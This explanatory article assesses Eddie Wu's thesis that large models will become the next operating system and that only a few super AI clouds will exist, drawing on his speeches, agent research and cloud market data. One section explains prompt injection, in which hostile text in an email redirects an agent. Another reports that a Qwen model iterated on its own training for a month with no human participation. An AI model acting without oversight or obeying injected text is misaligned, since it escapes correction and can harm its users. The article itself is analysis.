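# Eddie Wu's thesis that large language models are the next operating system

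## What did Eddie Wu claim?

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese) is the chief executive of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. On 24 September 2025, Wu said at the Apsara Conference, the annual event of Alibaba's cloud business in Hangzhou, that large AI models will be the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" will be the next computer. He added that perhaps only five or six such clouds worldwide will be able to meet the demand. Wu presented these claims as the reasoning behind Alibaba's strategy of supplying the chips, the cloud and the models together.

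Wu had a direct interest in the forecast because he ran the business that hopes to sell the computer he described. Besides leading the Alibaba group, he was chairman and chief executive of its cloud unit, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). By June 2026 he was personally leading Alibaba's AI work and heading a new group technology committee, according to *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. Tencent and ByteDance, two of Alibaba's main Chinese rivals, had each put someone other than the chief executive in charge of AI.

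A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, that can answer and act on instructions in ordinary language. Wu uses the term "large model", and Alibaba's own family of these models is called Qwen. These models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. An agent is a program in which a model plans steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task.

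An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, is the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs, keeps the programs separate and enforces permissions. A cloud is a network of data centres whose owner rents out computing over the internet. Wu uses "super AI cloud" to mean a worldwide cloud that can train models and run them for the public at the largest scale.

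### The speech of September 2025

The fullest English transcript is *Alibaba CEO* (2025), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Wu began by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like general abilities, "now appears inevitable" but is only a step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses humans and improves itself. He described three stages on the way to ASI. In the first, models learn from humans through the text accumulated on the internet. In the second, where Wu placed the present, they assist humans by breaking goals into steps, calling tools and writing code. In the third, they surpass humans, once they can learn from raw data about the physical world instead of human summaries of it and can rebuild their own training.

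Wu then turned to the computer industry and said, "Our first judgment is this: large models are the next-generation operating system." He meant that the model would act as a middle layer, taking a need the user states in ordinary language and coordinating the software and computing power to meet it. In his comparison, natural language serves as the programming language, agents as the applications, and context (the text and data a model can take into account at one time) as the memory. Two published protocols provide the connections, with MCP linking models to tools and A2A linking agents to each other.

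Wu concluded that "large models will consume software." Programs used to be expensive to write, so companies built them only for uses valuable enough to pay for the work. If anyone can describe a program and have a model write it, that limit disappears, and Wu expected the number of potential developers to rise from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. He also expected models to run on every kind of device. Today, programs usually send each request to a distant model, which Wu compared to the mainframe era, when many users at terminals shared one machine. He criticized this arrangement for poor long-term memory, slow responses and weak privacy.

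Alibaba Group's official account, *Alibaba Cloud’s Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), presents a narrower idea, in which Wu speaks of shaping Qwen into the "operating system of the AI era". That is an aim for one product, whereas in the speech he makes a forecast about a whole technology. The forecast could come true even if another company's model led.

Wu's second judgment, that "the Super AI Cloud will be the next-generation computer", follows from the first, since an operating system needs a machine to run on. He imagined each person having dozens or even hundreds of agents working around the clock. Running them would take millions of processors, with most of the work done by GPUs, the main chips for AI calculation, as well as networks, storage and electricity. Alibaba's cloud unit had already proposed in 2009 that "a data center is a single computer", according to China Daily (2024).

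Wu drew the most attention with his forecast that "there may be only five or six" such platforms worldwide in the future with the capacity to satisfy demand on this scale. Retellings make the forecast sound stronger than it was. Wu said "may", gave no date and named no companies. He was also talking only about the ability to serve demand at the very largest scale. He did not say that other cloud companies will go out of business, and smaller providers could go on serving particular countries or industries without contradicting him. Even Geopolitechs, in the summary above its own transcript, left out the qualification about demand and wrote only that five or six global platforms may exist.

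Wu then compared AI to a utility. He said AI will replace energy as the most important commodity, and clouds will generate and deliver most of it as tokens: "Tokens are the electricity of the future." This is slightly at odds with the earlier passage about models on every device. If much of the work moves to phones, cars and office machines, less of it has to pass through a super AI cloud. Wu's answer was "cloud–edge collaboration", a phrase that doesn't specify how the work would be divided.

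### Would Windows disappear?

Reports of the first judgment differ on whether large models will replace existing operating systems. In the Geopolitechs transcript, Wu says that the platform large models represent "will replace today's OS". According to GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), a news item from the same day, Wu said that the claim "does not mean that large models will replace operating systems like Windows or Linux". The condensed transcript in Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, contains neither sentence.

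The two accounts are more similar than they look, because both concern the position models would take. The GMT8 Press item goes on to describe models "taking on the position of existing operating systems". In the longer transcript, Wu likewise follows the word "replace" with a description of a layer between users, software and computing resources. He does not predict there that Windows or Linux will disappear from the underlying machines. His second judgment calls for vast halls of processors, storage and databases, which conventional system software will presumably still have to run.

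The explicit denial is poor evidence of Wu's own words, though. GMT8 Press' *The path to the ultimate goal of super artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the same outlet on the same day, introduced the speaker as Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, which casts doubt on the outlet's translations. The reading that best fits both texts is that Wu expects large models to take over the operating system's role as the layer through which people reach computing. In the transcript, he doesn't say whether Windows survives below that layer.

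### Before and after

Wu first made the operating-system claim in 2025. At the Apsara Conference in September 2024, he had argued that AI's greatest opportunity lay beyond smartphone apps. According to Alizila's *AliViews* (2024), Alibaba's own text of that speech, he said generative AI would gradually permeate and "eventually" control the digital world. He also made points that became part of the later thesis, saying that computing was shifting from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs and that the token was a "universal language" able to represent text, code, images, video and sound. He did not yet say how many clouds there would be.

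Wu was not the only one to make this comparison. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated text from Tsinghua University's institute AIR, treats the appearance of ChatGPT as the arrival of an operating system for AI and compares it to Windows and Linux in the PC era and iOS and Android in the smartphone era. Wu added the second half of the thesis, the claim about the machine underneath the operating system and how few companies could build it.

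On 7 November 2025 Wu spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, to a broader audience than Alibaba's own developers. The edited transcript by zhangxinyue (2025), *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, keeps the three stages and the claim that the cloud is the next computer, but it doesn't mention operating systems or the forecast of five or six. Wu was also more cautious about superintelligence. In September he said the path to ASI was "becoming clearer before our eyes", but in Wuzhen he said the third stage "remains far in the future". The editors cut the text for length, so the omissions alone are weak evidence that Wu had dropped those claims.

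At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu spoke instead of "machine thinking", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He argued that AI will turn thought into a commodity, as the Industrial Revolution did with physical power, until machines supply 1,000 times as much of it as people do. He also said that machines will end up with 99.9 percent of cognitive work, which is the same forecast expressed as a share (1,000 parts out of 1,001).

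One of Wu's figures changed in translation. Yicai Global quoted him as saying that machines account for under 3 percent of total thinking and that this share could grow by tens of thousands of times, but a 3 percent share can grow only about 33-fold before it reaches 100 percent. The journalist 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reported a mathematically consistent version, in which machine thinking today amounts to less than 3 percent of *human* thinking. Growing from 0.03 to 1,000 times human thinking would be an increase of roughly 33,000 times. What Wu counts as a unit of thinking is unclear, so the figure is better read as a statement of ambition than as a measurement.

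Wu's second forecast in 2026 was that the defining products of this era do not exist yet. He compared AI coding tools to the electric lights of 1882, which were useful but replaced something people already had. In this comparison, power stations come before new appliances. Wu named three pillars, AI models, AI chips and AI cloud, and committed Alibaba to building all three. In *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), the electrical comparison runs through the whole speech, with tokens as the electricity, chips as the generators and the cloud as a "super network" spanning the globe.

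Neither Yicai Global nor 澎湃新闻 reported that Wu compared anything to an operating system or forecast how many clouds there will be. He may have made either remark in passing. But the first of his 2025 judgments was evidently no longer central to his case, while he still made the second, now in terms borrowed from the power industry. The change is convenient for Alibaba, because a company can sell a great deal of computing power even if it loses the contest to own the dominant operating system.

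### What Wu has said about risk

Wu said very little about danger in these four speeches. In the 2024 text, he talked about AI controlling the digital world purely as an opportunity. Near the end of the September 2025 speech, he asked how people will coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, in the Geopolitechs transcript, "We are optimistic about the future", and gave reasons about productivity. He said that programmers already give one instruction at night and find a working system in the morning, and that past technological revolutions created new demands as they raised output. Wu did not propose a testing regime, a limit on self-improvement or a way to stop a system that misbehaves. In the transcript, he even described the models of the third stage as correcting their own biases.

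Two things help explain the tone. Afra called the speech the first serious evangelism for superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, and observed that China has no public figure comparable to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Wu was also talking to investors. In its introduction to the piece, ChinaTalk judged him sincere but thought the stock market explained more of the new rhetoric. KrASIA reported that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9 percent during the day.

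In Wuzhen, Wu was concerned about exclusion. He wanted the industry to make sure that elderly people, children and people with disabilities benefit from AI, and he closed by wishing for an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future. The word "secure" is the only reference to safety in the edited transcript.

In the 2026 speech, by 李's account, Wu said AI must align with human culture, aesthetics and values. He was discussing perception, and argued that a clever brain is not enough and that AI must also understand voices, images, facial expressions and movement as a person does. 李 then turns to Alibaba's new speech and image models. The remark sounds like a safety commitment, but Wu was not using "align" in the sense usual among AI researchers, which is getting a system to pursue what people actually intend, including when nobody is checking.

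The same article reports that Wu named recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence. In this process, a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds training data and judges the results. Alibaba said that its Qwen3.8-Max model had already done this for more than a month, through 33 effective rounds, with "zero" human participation. In 2025, Wu had reserved self-iteration for the third stage, when AI surpasses humans. Neither Yicai Global nor 澎湃新闻 reported any safeguards for the process.

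At the 2026 conference, it was Li Feifei, the cloud unit's chief technology officer (not the Stanford researcher of the same name), who raised security. According to 网易's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), Li said companies need security, control, trust and identity checks, among other things, before they can use agents on a large scale. These requirements are useful for a business product, but they do not address the question Wu asked the year before about living with a superior intelligence. Wu's closing line in 2026, as Yicai Global reported it, was "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become."

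## Does a large language model work like an operating system?

A large language model mostly doesn't work like an operating system in the technical sense. In current agents, the model interprets the request and chooses the next step, while conventional software allocates resources, runs the tools and enforces permissions. Several of the research groups that have taken the comparison furthest liken the model to a processor instead. Wu's claim is more plausible in the looser sense he seems to have intended, of a layer between people and computing. Whether models can serve as that layer depends heavily on whether other companies let agents use their apps.

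Wu supported the claim with five comparisons, and each holds only in part.

| Wu's comparison | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language is the programming language | People can get a working program by describing it | A programming language has exact rules. A request in English can be ambiguous, and a model may interpret it differently on two occasions |
| Agents are the software | Both carry out tasks for a user | An agent contains a lot of conventional software and calls on more of it |
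| Context is the memory | Both hold a limited amount of working data, and anything else has to be loaded in | Computer memory returns exactly what a program stored. A model can overlook or misread text in its context |
| MCP is the bus that connects devices | One standard connector replaces a custom one for every tool | MCP carries messages between programs, and the owner of a tool can refuse to connect it |
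| A2A is the interface between programs | Agents from different makers can find out what the others do and hand over tasks | A conventional interface fixes the meaning of each input. Two agents may understand the same task differently |

### Following one request

An operating system has six main jobs. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey from Tsinghua University.

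- It shares out the processor, deciding which program runs next.
- It manages memory.
- It drives devices such as disks, screens and network cards.
- It isolates programs, so that one cannot read or damage another's data.
- It enforces permissions.
- It offers programs a stable interface, so that they keep working when the hardware changes.

Suppose a user types "move tomorrow's meeting and tell everyone" into an agent on a laptop. A typical agent would handle the request roughly as follows.

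1. The operating system reads the keystrokes, passes the text to the agent program and gives that program time on the processor.
2. The agent software assembles the context. It adds standing instructions, today's date, descriptions of the available tools and any saved notes about the user, and sends all of this to the model over a connection that the operating system manages.
3. The model works out that it needs tomorrow's calendar and writes a call to the calendar tool. At this point the call is only text.
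4. The agent software parses the text, checks that the tool exists and that the user has allowed it, and runs the call. The operating system provides the network connection and protects the stored login details.
5. The agent software adds the result to the context. The model finds the meeting, compares the free times and picks a new one. If there are two meetings tomorrow, it should ask which one the user means.
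6. The model writes two more calls, one to change the calendar entry and one to send a message to the people invited.
7. The agent software pauses for approval, because a sent message is hard to take back. The operating system displays the question and reads the answer.
8. The agent software runs both calls and returns the results to the model, which writes a short confirmation for the operating system to display.

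The model's contributions in steps 3, 5 and 6 make the agent useful, and no earlier operating system could have made them. But the model does none of the six jobs on the list. It doesn't do them in the data centre where it runs either, since conventional software there divides the chips among many users' requests.

Lin and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which found that only about 1.6 percent of its code was AI decision logic. The rest handled things like safety controls, tools and context. It is easy to read too much into this figure because it leaves out the model itself, where most of the decision-making happens.

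### Where the idea came from

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and head of AI at Tesla, popularised the comparison two years before Wu's speech. In 2023 he called large language models "the kernel process of a new Operating System". The kernel is an operating system's core program. In an introductory talk that November, he put the model at the centre of a system tying together tools, files, images and sound, according to Willison's (2023) summary.

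Karpathy returned to the idea in a talk on 17 June 2025, which Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises. In his own notes, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he compares models to utilities and chip factories as well as operating systems, and says computing is back in about the 1960s. Wu made similar comparisons with electricity and mainframes three months later.

Wu's list of comparisons appeared even earlier in *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge et al., 2023), which matched the model with the operating system, agents with applications, natural language with the programming interface, and the context with memory. Wu could add MCP and A2A because Anthropic had since published MCP, in November 2024, and Google had published A2A, in April 2025.

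In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) built a working system based on the comparison between context and memory. Operating systems use virtual memory, which makes a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context as the fast memory and a searchable database as the disk. When the context is about 70 percent full, the software warns the model, which can then save important facts. When the context is full, the software replaces a batch of old messages with a summary. The originals stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

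The team tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent correctly with only a summary of those conversations and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. The summary had lost many details, which made it a weak baseline, but the gain is still large.

MemGPT is the best example of a model doing part of an operating system's work, since the model chooses what to save and what to load, but it is less dependable than an operating system. When an ordinary program needs data that has moved to disk, the hardware detects that it is missing and the operating system fetches it. Nothing alerts a model when it needs a fact that it has saved but not loaded, a failure that the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness".

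In *AIOS*, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a fuller system, whose kernel schedules agents, stores their memories, runs their tools and checks what each may access. They treat each language model as a "core", like a processor core. The kernel is ordinary software and relies on a conventional operating system to reach the hardware.

Mei and colleagues reported that AIOS made agents run up to 2.1 times faster. They had up to 250 agents work on programming problems while sharing one small model on a single graphics card, which could handle only one request at a time. They measured the calls completed per second and the time agents spent waiting. In one comparison, the job took 152 minutes without AIOS and 74 minutes with it, and the average wait fell from 9.8 minutes to 3.0.

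The gain came from queueing requests. Without AIOS, agents sent requests that overflowed the card's memory, failed and had to be sent again. The experiment is good evidence that agents sharing a scarce model need a scheduler, but the scheduler was conventional software that allocated the model as a resource. A large cloud would probably gain less, because modern software for serving models already queues and groups requests.

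Later researchers have disagreed about how much new system software agents need. *LiteCUA* (2025) builds on AIOS with an agent that operates a whole computer through MCP. *Quine* (2026) instead runs agents as ordinary processes of a conventional operating system, on the grounds that agent frameworks keep rebuilding schedulers and message channels that operating systems already have. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre design, defines an agent operating system whose kernel does not have to run a model.

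Lin and colleagues reviewed 188 works and proposed a compromise. They divide the system into a probabilistic part, where the model generates answers and plans, and a deterministic part, where ordinary software handles scheduling and control. They compare the model to the processor and the agent software to the operating system. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but it describes existing agents better than Wu's thesis does.

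### Objections to the comparison

An operating system must apply its rules the same way every time, and models do not do this reliably. Their answers can vary between runs, and even with the randomness switched off, a small change in wording can change the result. Nobody could rely on a model to guard private files if it opened one to the wrong program once in a thousand requests. A defender of Wu can reply that computers have always run unreliable programs safely by confining them, so a model only has to plan well within limits that other software enforces. That is a sound way to build agents, but it leaves the guarding, which is much of an operating system's purpose, to the other software.

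Security is a harder problem, because a model receives instructions and data together. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive as tokens in one context, so hostile text in the email can redirect the agent. Researchers call this prompt injection, and Karpathy discussed it later in the 2023 talk where he presented the operating-system idea. Conventional operating systems limit this kind of damage by keeping each program's memory separate and reserving sensitive operations for the kernel.

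The best reply is that early computers also lacked these protections, and engineers added them over time. Until models have something equivalent, designers can put the protection outside them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* assumes that models may be wrong or under an attacker's influence, so it requires deterministic software to make the safety decisions. A hijacked agent can then do only what its permissions allow.

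A useful assistant needs many permissions. The agent in the example above can read a calendar and send messages, which is already enough to leak private appointments. In *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, Sacks (2026) quotes the AI strategist Nate Jones as saying that "broad permissions create a massive attack surface". Asking the user to approve important steps helps, but it makes the assistant less convenient.

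The most commercially important objection is that models are easy to swap. Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used open-source AI software, made this argument at Alibaba Cloud's own forum in Shanghai in July 2026. According to 赵, in *阿里云WAIC论坛*, Collier called the model the agent's brain but said it was no longer the only core. He expected companies to use several models at once, including their own specialised models and customised versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would therefore need to decouple their agents from the underlying models.

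Collier's organisation has an interest in the software around models, but existing systems support his argument. AIOS can run the same agents on GPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the user's own machine. People usually stay with an operating system because their programs, files and habits depend on it. An agent's saved memories, tool connections and permissions are mostly kept in the agent software, so the owner of that software can keep customers when they switch models.

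Steven Hoi, who leads Alibaba's work on AI for phones, has in effect given the best answer. He argues that the model limits what an agent can do, and that the model and the software around it have to develop together. If a company tunes them as a pair, replacing the model could make the agent worse. This would slow switching, but it favours companies that own both parts over those that own only the model.

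### Are models consuming software?

Wu predicted that "large models will consume software" and that nearly all software might take the form of agents that models generate. The best available test of the early stages is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

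Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits (recorded changes to code). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases of finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release.

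They also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience.

These results count against a rapid takeover, but they only partly test Wu's prediction. He expected people to make software for their own needs, and a tool that someone builds for one office may never appear in an app store. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use. The effects on coding were larger for less active developers, which fits Wu's expectation that many more people will write programs.

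At the Shanghai forum, Yang Xinjun, who runs Alibaba Cloud's database business, said agents had created about 120,000 PostgreSQL databases in a few months, compared with roughly 40,000 created in the previous five years. PostgreSQL is conventional software, first released in the 1990s. If Yang's figures are right, agents are "consuming" software partly in the sense that they use a lot of it.

### Who controls the phone?

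Phones offer a direct test of the idea that people will use their apps through models. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons as a person would. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a demonstration in which it compared prices across shopping apps, including Alibaba's Taobao, without special arrangements with their owners.

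The apps' owners reacted within days. Users reported that Tencent's WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to run it, and two large banks told customers through their apps to turn the assistant off, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Tencent said it had taken no special action and existing security controls might be responsible. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that several Alibaba apps, including Taobao, were also blocking logins from the phone. Sacks adds that Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, blocked it too. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function and restricted the assistant's use in financial apps and games.

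Alibaba and the other owners had real security reasons to object. The assistant had access to everything on the screen, and banks could not tell its taps from the customer's. They also had commercial reasons. If an assistant chooses the product, Taobao may still make the sale but loses the chance to show recommendations and advertisements. Sacks found no consensus in China about which motive mattered more.

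ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a system of permissions. For 30 days, its assistant would operate only third-party apps whose developers had agreed. After that, it could begin operating apps whose developers had not objected, depending on the apps' level of risk, but not those whose developers had refused. 每日经济新闻 (2026), in *“豆包手机二代”落地*, tested the new phone on its first day of sale and found that the assistant could open WeChat, Taobao and the food-delivery app Meituan but could not carry out tasks inside them.

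Yicai Global reported in *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) that 151 apps had refused by the end of the 30 days, including WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. 深蓝财经 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机*, counted 155, with 23 from Alibaba's family of companies. So far, app owners, including Alibaba, have been able to keep a model out of the position Wu described. The refusals may also mean that app owners take the threat seriously.

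App companies may be more willing to let agents in if they can set the terms. 深蓝财经 reports that in June 2026 WeChat began letting developers of the mini programs inside its app open their services to AI. Developers choose which functions an agent may call, so the agent does not have to operate the on-screen interface.

Alibaba launched Qwen Intelligence, a package of models, agent software and safety controls for phone makers, on 22 September 2026. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) names the Chinese manufacturer Honor as the first customer. One agent plans tasks, another operates apps and a third creates images. If a user asked it to arrange a business trip, the planning agent would divide the job into flights, a hotel, calendar entries and an itinerary.

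According to 智东西's *不造手机，阿里凭什么做AI手机“Agent底座”？* (2026), Alibaba's agent for operating apps uses an official interface where one exists and otherwise reads the screen and taps, as Doubao does. It refuses illegal or high-risk requests and leaves decisions about money or deleting data to the user. Alibaba is therefore selling phone makers a screen-reading technique that its own apps block when ByteDance uses it.

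智东西 reports an overall accuracy of 91.8 percent for the system on Honor's phones, apparently from the companies' own tests. At that rate, about one task in twelve goes wrong. That may be tolerable in an assistant that asks before paying, but it would not be tolerable in an operating system.

Alibaba and Honor also divide the work much as the meeting example does. Hoi assigns reliable execution, permissions and privacy to the operating system and the environment the agent runs in. Fang Fei, a product head at Honor, said complex agents cannot run directly on a model and need a framework for scheduling, planning and using tools, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* (2026). The division is not strict, because the two companies are developing models and solutions for these phones together. In July, Chen's *Alibaba to team up with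 Honor* (2026) reported that Honor had been developing an "Agentic OS" and that the two companies planned to work more closely on an operating system for AI devices.

Qwen is also about to reach iPhones in China. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) says it will arrive with iOS 27.3 in December. Wang Xiaojie, an AI researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said this was the first time a leading global device maker had used a Chinese model as its main system-level AI in China. This gives Qwen a much larger audience, but Apple's software determines where it appears, and users choose whether to turn it on.

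## Will there be only five or six AI clouds?

There will probably not be a single world market with only five or six AI clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 61 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, so Wu is right that few companies can operate at the largest scale. But he gives no reason for the number to be five or six, and new companies are still entering the market. American export rules that took effect in November 2026 are also pushing the American and Chinese markets further apart.

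### Wu's argument, step by step

The argument in the Geopolitechs transcript has four steps.

1. Each person will have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock.
2. Running them will take millions of processors working together, and the energy to power them.
3. Only companies with very large infrastructure and "deep full-stack capabilities" (chips, networks, storage and models designed to fit together) can supply this.
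4. Few companies can build all of that, so perhaps five or six such clouds will exist.

Wu's argument also depends on three unstated premises. The first is that the cost per token keeps falling as a cloud grows. If a cloud with ten million chips can't produce tokens more cheaply than a cloud with one million, the smaller one can stay in business. The second is that smaller providers and people's own devices can't together meet the demand. The third is that governments will let customers buy from any cloud in the world.

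The second step is stronger for training models than for running them. Training a large model is one job that must be spread across many closely linked chips, whereas a million people's agents are a million separate jobs, which many data centres can share. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a similar distinction from James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer. He said in November 2026 that Tencent's cloud mostly runs models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Wu's first step is about running agents, so it gives less support to the need for huge single clouds than he suggests.

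High demand also doesn't imply few suppliers. The number of companies a market can hold depends on total demand divided by the smallest size at which a company can compete, so rising demand alone makes room for more. Wu didn't estimate either quantity. Near the end of the speech he imagined each person relying on the equivalent of 100 GPUs, but six clouds with ten million GPUs each could supply that to only 600,000 people. Faster chips will narrow the gap, but "five or six" still seems unlikely to have come from a calculation of demand.

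Wu's criticism of programs that send each request to a distant model is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, since a super AI cloud is a computer that people reach remotely. He also said Alibaba had released more than 300 open Qwen models, with over 600 million downloads. Anyone can run those models on a rival's cloud, or run the smaller ones on a laptop.

### The world needs only five computers

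Greg Papadopoulos, chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made a very similar forecast in 2006. He was alluding to a remark that IBM's president Thomas Watson probably never made, that the world market was about five computers. Papadopoulos used "computer" to mean a worldwide network of data centres run as one machine. Dempsey (2007), in *Only five computers*, quotes him predicting "more or less, five hyperscale, pan-global broadband computing services giants". He expected a few dozen national or regional companies below them, and then specialists, as in the energy business.

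He listed Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and Salesforce as examples but declined to bet on any of them. He did bet that at least one of the five, perhaps the largest, would be "the Great Computer of China". Prabhakar Raghavan, then Yahoo's head researcher, agreed with the forecast, according to Dawn's *Scientists probe theory of a world with only 5 computers*.

The forecast was roughly right. Nearly ten years later, a columnist for Computable, a Dutch-language technology publication, judged that Papadopoulos had been too cautious, because only Amazon, Google and Microsoft had reached the top scale. The same three lead in 2026, followed by many smaller companies. Salesforce has about 2 percent of the market, while Yahoo and eBay have dropped out of the rankings. China's Alibaba has a large cloud, but it is far from the largest in the world. Battelle (2011) named about five likely winners,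 including the same three leaders. He also named Apple and IBM, which did not become giants of this market.

Like Alibaba, Sun had something to sell. Papadopoulos expected the giants to buy their equipment from a few expert suppliers and hoped Sun would be one, but Oracle bought Sun. The giants have since moved into the equipment business themselves, and Google now even sells systems built on its own AI chips.

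One reply from the time, Microsoft's *Trust me, the world needs more than 5 computers*, is still relevant to Wu. It accepted that computing would come to resemble a utility, but said that the processing power on people's desks wasn't going away soon. Microsoft had a stake in this claim because it made most of its money from desktop computing, but the claim was right. People kept buying more powerful devices of their own as giant clouds grew.

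### Who is large enough in 2026?

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, publishes the most widely used estimates of cloud market share. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's figures for July to September 2026, when businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure, 55 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure at the four largest American spenders, and Ganglani reports capital expenditure at Tencent and Alibaba.

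| Company | Share of world cloud market, Q3 2026 | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Microsoft | 19% | over $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Google | 16% | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | not listed | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Tencent | about 1% | $12.2 billion | no figure |
| Alibaba | 4% | $7.5 billion | no figure |

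Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three. Company-wide spending also includes things other than AI, but even the $51.1 billion of Amazon's total that went to its cloud business is nearly seven times what the entire Alibaba group spent.

A reasonable threshold for a super AI cloud today is at least $100 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and 10 percent of the world market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google meet both tests. Meta meets the spending test but does not appear among the cloud sellers. Alibaba meets neither, and its third-quarter spending would come to only about $30 billion over a full year.

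The count depends heavily on the threshold. If market share is the only criterion and the minimum is 4 percent, Oracle and Alibaba qualify and there are five clouds. Lowering the minimum to 3 percent adds a sixth, SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026. Saying that Wu's forecast has already come true would therefore mean putting Amazon in the same class as a company with less than an eighth of its share.

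Alibaba looks far stronger at home. 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Alibaba had 42 percent of China's "full-stack AI cloud" market in the first half of 2026, more than the next three companies combined. ByteDance's Volcano Engine came second, followed by Baidu and Tencent. The category closely matches how Alibaba describes itself, so it probably favors the company. This market was also small compared with the world market, at 58 billion yuan (about $9 billion) over the six months.

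The spending figures support Wu's view that few companies can afford to compete. In 2025 he predicted that worldwide AI investment would exceed $4 trillion over five years. Fitzgerald expects the four American companies to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

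### Is the market concentrating?

The cloud market as a whole is not currently becoming more concentrated. The three largest providers held 62 percent of it in the third quarter of 2025 and 61 percent a year later, according to Synergy. Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three. The market doubled in eight quarters, and the growth has drawn in companies that barely sold cloud services a few years ago.

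Some of these are specialists that rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds. CoreWeave, the best known, has reached 2 percent of the world market. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, also lists Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fast growers, and reports that neoclouds are weakening established providers' position. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will find profitability "a huge challenge" and that "there will be consolidation". If he is right, today's variety of providers may partly reflect a shortage of chips and plenty of willing investors.

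AI laboratories are the other newcomers. By sales, SpaceX ranked sixth in the third quarter, Anthropic had 2 percent of the market and OpenAI about 1 percent. But a laboratory that rents its machines from Amazon or Google adds a seller without adding a data-centre owner. Meta is the clearest case of an AI developer that builds for itself on the scale of the giants, though Fitzgerald notes that it is putting up only a fifth of the $41 billion for two projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished sites. If other AI developers can raise money this way, they won't need as much cash as the giants have to get data centres of that size.

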